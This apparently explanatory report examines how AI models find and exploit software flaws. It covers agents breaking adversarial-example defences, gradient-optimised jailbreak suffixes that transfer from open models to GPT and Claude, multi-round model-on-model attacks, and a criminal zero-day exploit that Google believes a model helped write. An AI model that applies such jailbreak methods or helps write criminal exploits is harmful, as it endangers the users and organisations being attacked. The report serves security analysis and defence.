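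Researchers searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. Most of the others failed, often because they relied on outdated software. The researchers added 24 defences from a self-study course, which teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent received the code and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures within a set limit so that the defended classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

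The agent worked through four stages: getting the defence to classify a picture, computing a gradient, taking one step along it with the fast gradient sign method, and extending that to many steps as in PGD. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, added higher scores to those of the March preprint:

| Attacker | Published in | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
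| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in research code, so a test with only exercises would have missed most of the difference between them.

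According to the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 defences running in a usable form. Of the other 31, it obtained a gradient for 22, made the single step work on 13 and broke 11. Some of its gradients did not point in a useful direction. When a defence hid its gradient in the way Athalye and colleagues described in 2018, the agent never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks.

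Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since even giving the agent the attack paper did not noticeably raise its success. In *Claudini*, by contrast, access to earlier methods made a large difference. One likely reason is that the *Claudini* agents received working code with measured results, which they could run and modify immediately. They were also newer models and did not have to repair old software first.

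All the scores in the table are from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The two studies still suggest how to divide the work. Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should have to survive an agent like theirs, which would automate the adaptive testing that Nasr and colleagues recommend. A small laboratory could afford the computing, since each run used five graphics processors and a subscription of at most $200. But a failed attack is informative only if the agent had a working gradient, which the developers of a defence can ensure much more easily than an outsider can.

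### Models whose gradients are secret

The algorithms in *Claudini* need the target's gradients, which can't be computed without the model's weights, and the companies behind closed models such as GPT and Claude do not release those. Only the developer can therefore run this search directly on a closed model, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with open models.

Attackers can try to get around the restriction by optimising a suffix on open models and then using it on a closed one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues did this with Vicuna and a similar open model. They tried a few suffixes on each harmful request, and at least one worked for 87% of requests on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. They suggest that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Longer optimisation eventually made the suffixes work less well on other models. A more powerful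 algorithm may therefore produce suffixes that work better on the model it optimises against but no better on others, and the experiments in *Claudini* do not settle this.

Attackers can also work without gradients. The library in *Claudini* included four gradient-free methods, and the best of them averaged a loss of 10.5 on random targets, compared with 1.85 for the Opus algorithm, so gradients clearly help a great deal in forcing a model to output particular tokens. But real attackers rarely need particular tokens, and Panfilov and colleagues dropped features designed for jailbreaks from two of the four methods when adapting them to the task.

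An attacker that sees only a model's replies can still learn from them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, with the attackers revising their approach after each reply. The attackers succeeded in at most 1% of cases when only the first round counted, and in 7.9% to 16.8% when they had 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, but they made three times as many attempts.

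Keeping a model's weights secret also helps little if its other safeguards are weak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attacks on four closed models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Every weakness they found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed.

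## Attackers who find flaws first: the criminal zero-day of May 2026

Researchers and companies ran all the searches described so far and reported or published much of what they found. Criminals and spies keep their discoveries secret, so defenders usually learn of them only once an attack is under way. In May 2026, Google reported that it had found a criminal zero-day before the planned attack.

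### A script with an invented score

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes well-known cybercriminals who were planning a mass attack together. They had a Python script that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google named neither the criminals nor the tool.

The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password skip two-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code from a phone. According to Google, a developer had written an assumption about whom to trust into the code, and it contradicted the requirement for a second factor.

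In a simplified version, suppose a program doesn't require the code for requests from its own backup service, but recognises those requests by a label that anyone can attach. A fuzzer would miss this flaw because nothing crashes, as with the online shop's invoices, but someone reading the source code could notice it.

Google inferred from the script that a language model had helped write it. The script had tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus and a textbook layout. It also gave the flaw a score on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale. The score is the strongest evidence, because the flaw had not been registered and had no official score. A criminal has little reason to invent one, but a model might well include one as part of a complete-looking script.

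Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not believe the model was Gemini. The evidence that a model helped write the exploit is much stronger than the evidence that one helped find the flaw. If a person had found the flaw and then asked a model for a script, the comments and the invented score would look the same. Google adds that models are good at noticing such contradictions, but people find them too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, which is stronger than Google's wording, "we believe".

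Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they released a patch. Google says its discovery may have prevented the attack, but SiliconANGLE reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with the exploit.

The timing mattered because a patch released before criminals launch a mass attack can remove much of a zero-day's value, provided that people install it. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, Google's chief analyst John Hultquist explains that criminals have to alert their victims to extort money, which makes it hard to use a zero-day for long. Their best option is to attack many targets quickly.

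### How defenders learn of attacks they did not invent

Many discoveries come from *incident response*, in which investigators work backwards through logs and leftover files after a break-in to find out how the intruder got in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of these investigations, carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary. Exploits were the most common way in, at 32% of intrusions. Victims were the first to notice the break-in in only 52% of cases.

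Investigators can also arrive too late to see how a break-in began. Intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days, working from network devices that usually cannot run security software. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so the record of the first break-in was gone.

A *honeypot* is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to log in is probably an attacker. Hackaday (2026) describes how honeypots and shared reports revealed attacks in November 2026, after a researcher found a login flaw affecting some installations of OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely. The security company GreyNoise watched a group break into its honeypots in Southeast Asia and install a backdoor that a model had apparently written. A second company connected other attacks to botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and a third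 saw attempts from thirteen addresses in nine countries.

On 9 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list and gave federal agencies three days to patch it. Organisations that had not seen any of these attacks themselves could then act on others' observations.

Honeypots detect indiscriminate attacks well, but a spy who targets a single ministry may never touch a honeypot. Honeypots also show how long old flaws remain useful to attackers. In Zero Day Clock (2026) data for the first week of September, attackers were still trying flaws registered in 2017 and 2018.

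Some discoveries are accidental. The security company Bitdefender was analysing banking malware when one file crashed its systems. The file exploited a difference in how two parts of Android read an app, and merely installing such an app could make a phone crash in an endless loop. According to Hackaday, the software the criminals used to disguise the malware had mangled the file, so they may not have known what they had found. Google decided that the flaw was not a security issue.

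### Measuring the race

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count zero-days that attackers used before a patch was public:

| Year | Zero-days used in attacks | Of these, used by groups seeking money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 10 |
| 2024 | 78 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 9 |

Google could not attribute every zero-day to a group, so the last column is a minimum. The totals include only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, so they omit any zero-day that spies are still using in secret. Every flaw in the 2025 figure now has a patch. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues think this is partly because browsers have become harder to attack and partly because attackers have become better at hiding.

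Estimates of how quickly attackers act differ widely. The table combines figures from Google, VulnCheck and the security company Rapid7. Google's figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, VulnCheck's from Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026), and Rapid7's from Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

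| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Google: mean time from patch to first attack | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck: median time from CVE entry to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck: share exploited by the day of the CVE entry | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7: average time from disclosure to attack, severe flaws | not given | 3 days (third quarter of 2026) |

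A negative time means the attack came before the patch. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 36 days before its patch and two others 5 and 10 days after their patches. The mean is (−36 + 5 + 10) / 3 = −7 days, even though two of the three patches came before the attacks. A few long-running zero-days can pull the mean down in this way, so Google's figure doesn't necessarily mean attackers usually have a week's head start.

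The other differences come largely from what each company counts. Rapid7's average covers only severe flaws, and it tracked 43 newly exploited ones in the quarter. VulnCheck includes hundreds of lesser flaws, some of them years old when first attacked. In VulnCheck's data, the typical wait before an attack became shorter, but attackers exploited flaws before publication less often.

All of these figures exclude flaws that nobody ever attacks, which are the great majority. The three-day wait is therefore a poor forecast for a newly published flaw picked at random.

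Patching takes much longer. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 (SecurityWeek, 2026). Organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before, while the typical organisation had about 50% more of them to patch. The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so it predates the much larger patch releases of 2026.

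By Rapid7's count, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, long before the typical organisation finished patching. These early attacks don't reach everyone, so an organisation can still avoid much of the risk by patching its exposed machines first.

### More discoveries without as many more attacks

Microsoft fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities in its November 2026 release, including one that attackers were known to be using. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the company's total for the year at more than 5,100. A year earlier it had averaged around 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase.

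According to Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching software, about 95,000 flaws across all vendors had received CVE numbers by then, and CISA had added 217 to its list of exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock counted only 57,883 published entries in the first eight months, so either discovery accelerated sharply in the autumn or the 95,000 includes CVE numbers whose entries were not yet public.

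Dividing 217 by 95,000 gives 0.2%, but this is not the chance that attackers will use a given flaw. CISA can add a flaw to its list years after the CVE entry appears, and the list includes only exploitation CISA knows about. The number of CVE entries has also grown for reasons unrelated to danger. Zero Day Clock points out that more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers.

One reason attacks can grow more slowly than discoveries is that many flaws are of little use on their own. Of the 1,093 that Microsoft fixed, 535 let an attacker gain more power on a machine only if they already had some access to it. By contrast, 34 of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's count required neither a login nor any action by the victim.

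Attackers also have limited time and staff. A gang that can run three campaigns a month will not run thirty just because it has ten times as many flaws to choose from, especially while flaws from 2017 still work. And some discoveries prevent attacks, because the maker fixes the flaw before any criminal finds it.

VulnCheck's figures support this, though not quite as headlines suggested. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same share as for all flaws. An equal share is not reassuring in itself, because if it held while discoveries doubled, the number of exploited flaws would double too.

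The totals are more encouraging. VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and 495 in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). At that pace, 2026 would end with 990, 12% more than 2025. However, some of the 1,061 flaws were only weeks or months old, and the median time before an attack was 80 days, so the count of 14 will probably rise.

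Newer figures point to a larger increase. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that CVE numbers were up 114% on all of 2025 and exploits up 70%. It doesn't define "exploits", which can mean published code as well as attacks, and published code is a poor guide to attacks. Peterson's *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026) found that by mid-August VulnCheck had reviewed 87% as many public exploits and write-ups as in all of 2025. But fake exploits written by AI had become common, and the usual reason for rejecting a repository was that it contained no exploit.

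Rapid7 says that an AI-driven surge in exploitation "hasn't materialized", but exploitation was already rising before the largest wave of AI discoveries. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers used in 2025, compared with 71 in 2024.

### Finding the same flaw twice

If a defender finds a flaw and takes three months to fix it, the danger in the meantime depends partly on whether someone else independently finds the same flaw, which is called *rediscovery*. Governments that keep zero-days for spying face the same risk, because their enemies may also find and use the flaws they leave unfixed.

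Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% have a second independent discoverer within a year. For a set of 200 flaws, the first estimate implies about 11 rediscoveries in a year and the second implies 30 to 40.

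Differences between the two samples probably explain much of the gap. The exploits in the RAND study belonged to skilled people who wanted flaws that would stay secret. The other study used flaws that people had reported to software makers, in popular products that many others were also searching. Neither study could count rediscoveries by attackers who told nobody, so both rates may be too low.

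OpenSSH (2026) reported in its release notes of 11 August that its developers had seen "a number of cases" in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. The developers inferred that attackers can probably find these flaws too, and began releasing fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version.

The notes give no total, so nobody can compare this experience with the rates from 2017. Rediscovery has plausibly become more common now that many people can run the same few models on the same code. But in Unit 42's comparison, the other models did not find most of the flaws that one model found, which suggests that the overlap depends heavily on which models people use.

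A second discovery of a flaw isn't always independent of the first. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026) reports that in October, Microsoft credited two Fujitsu researchers and Benoît Sevens, who used Anthropic's Claude, with finding a Windows flaw that attackers were already exploiting. If any of them found it by studying an attack, that discovery isn't evidence of how likely two independent searches are to find the same flaw.

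### Estimating the total from the overlap

The overlap between two searches can also show roughly how many flaws exist. Biologists use the same idea, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program, another finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 150, or 20%. If the second team's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, then the first team found about 20% of the total as well, and the total is

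200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together the teams know of 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 flaws, which leaves about 680 that neither has found. The earlier estimate from DARPA's contest used the same reasoning, with the planted flaws as the marked fish. The Good-Turing estimate used in fuzzing instead measures the chance that the next input shows something new.

The estimate of 1,000 is too low if both teams use similar tools. Suppose the program actually has 2,500 flaws, but both teams use fuzzers that can reach only 1,000 of them. The first team finds 200 of those (20%) and the second finds 150 (15%). If their searches are otherwise independent, they will have 20% × 15% × 1,000 = 30 flaws in common. The formula again gives 1,000, which leaves out the 1,500 flaws the fuzzers can't reach. If the teams had found the same number of flaws by searching all 2,500 independently, they would have shared only about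 12.

The formula will instead overestimate the total if the teams agree to search different files, because they will find few of the same flaws. The method works best when the teams search the same code by unrelated means, such as fuzzing and manual review.

### Who gains from cheap discovery

Software makers have some advantages over attackers. They can search their code before anyone else has a copy, they know what it is supposed to do, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. Microsoft already uses a system of several models to search Windows for flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck concludes from his exploitation figures that frontier models are, for now, more likely to help defenders than attackers.

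Attackers can narrow the knowledge gap by stealing code. Charrier and colleagues warn that the spies behind a 2025 BRICKSTORM campaign took intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code, and could use it to look for new zero-days. Attackers also need only one suitable flaw, while defenders have to find it, fix it and install the fix on every machine.

Published patches help attackers too, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal the flaw. This comparison used to take specialist work, but a model that can read code can do much of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them.

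Installing every patch immediately would remove this opportunity, but patches can break things, so companies often test them first. In the run-up to October, Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch to repair what its September updates had broken. More frequent releases, like those of OpenSSH, shorten the wait for a fix but give administrators more to install.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Take a program with 1,000 flaws, of which a defender finds 200 and an attacker independently finds 150. The defender will have found 20% of the attacker's flaws. If the defender fixes all 200 in time, the attacker still has 120. Now let cheaper searching multiply what both sides find:

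| Flaws found by defender and attacker | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender fixes all | If the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 150 | 120 | 135 |
| 400 and 300 | 180 | 240 |
| 800 and 600 | 120 | 360 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, making flaws easier to find helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender, who eventually finds nearly all of them. If the defender repairs only half of what it finds, the attacker does better at every step in the table. The example ignores new flaws that programmers add and assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar tools, the defender's repairs will remove more of the flaws the attacker has found, but the attacker is also more likely to already know about any flaw the defender has found and not repaired.

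The backlog of unfixed reports from Project Glasswing looks more like the last column, while a browser that updates itself within days is closer to the middle column. Goettl's breakdown of the flaws exploited in 2026 shows a similar divide. About four in ten were in operating systems, browsers and other software that regular patching can protect quickly. Another 44% were in products such as edge devices, the routers and firewalls between a company's network and the internet, where he thinks patching alone is not enough. Easier discovery has probably already helped defenders of the first group, but a new patch for a neglected router may help attackers more than it helps an owner who never installs it.
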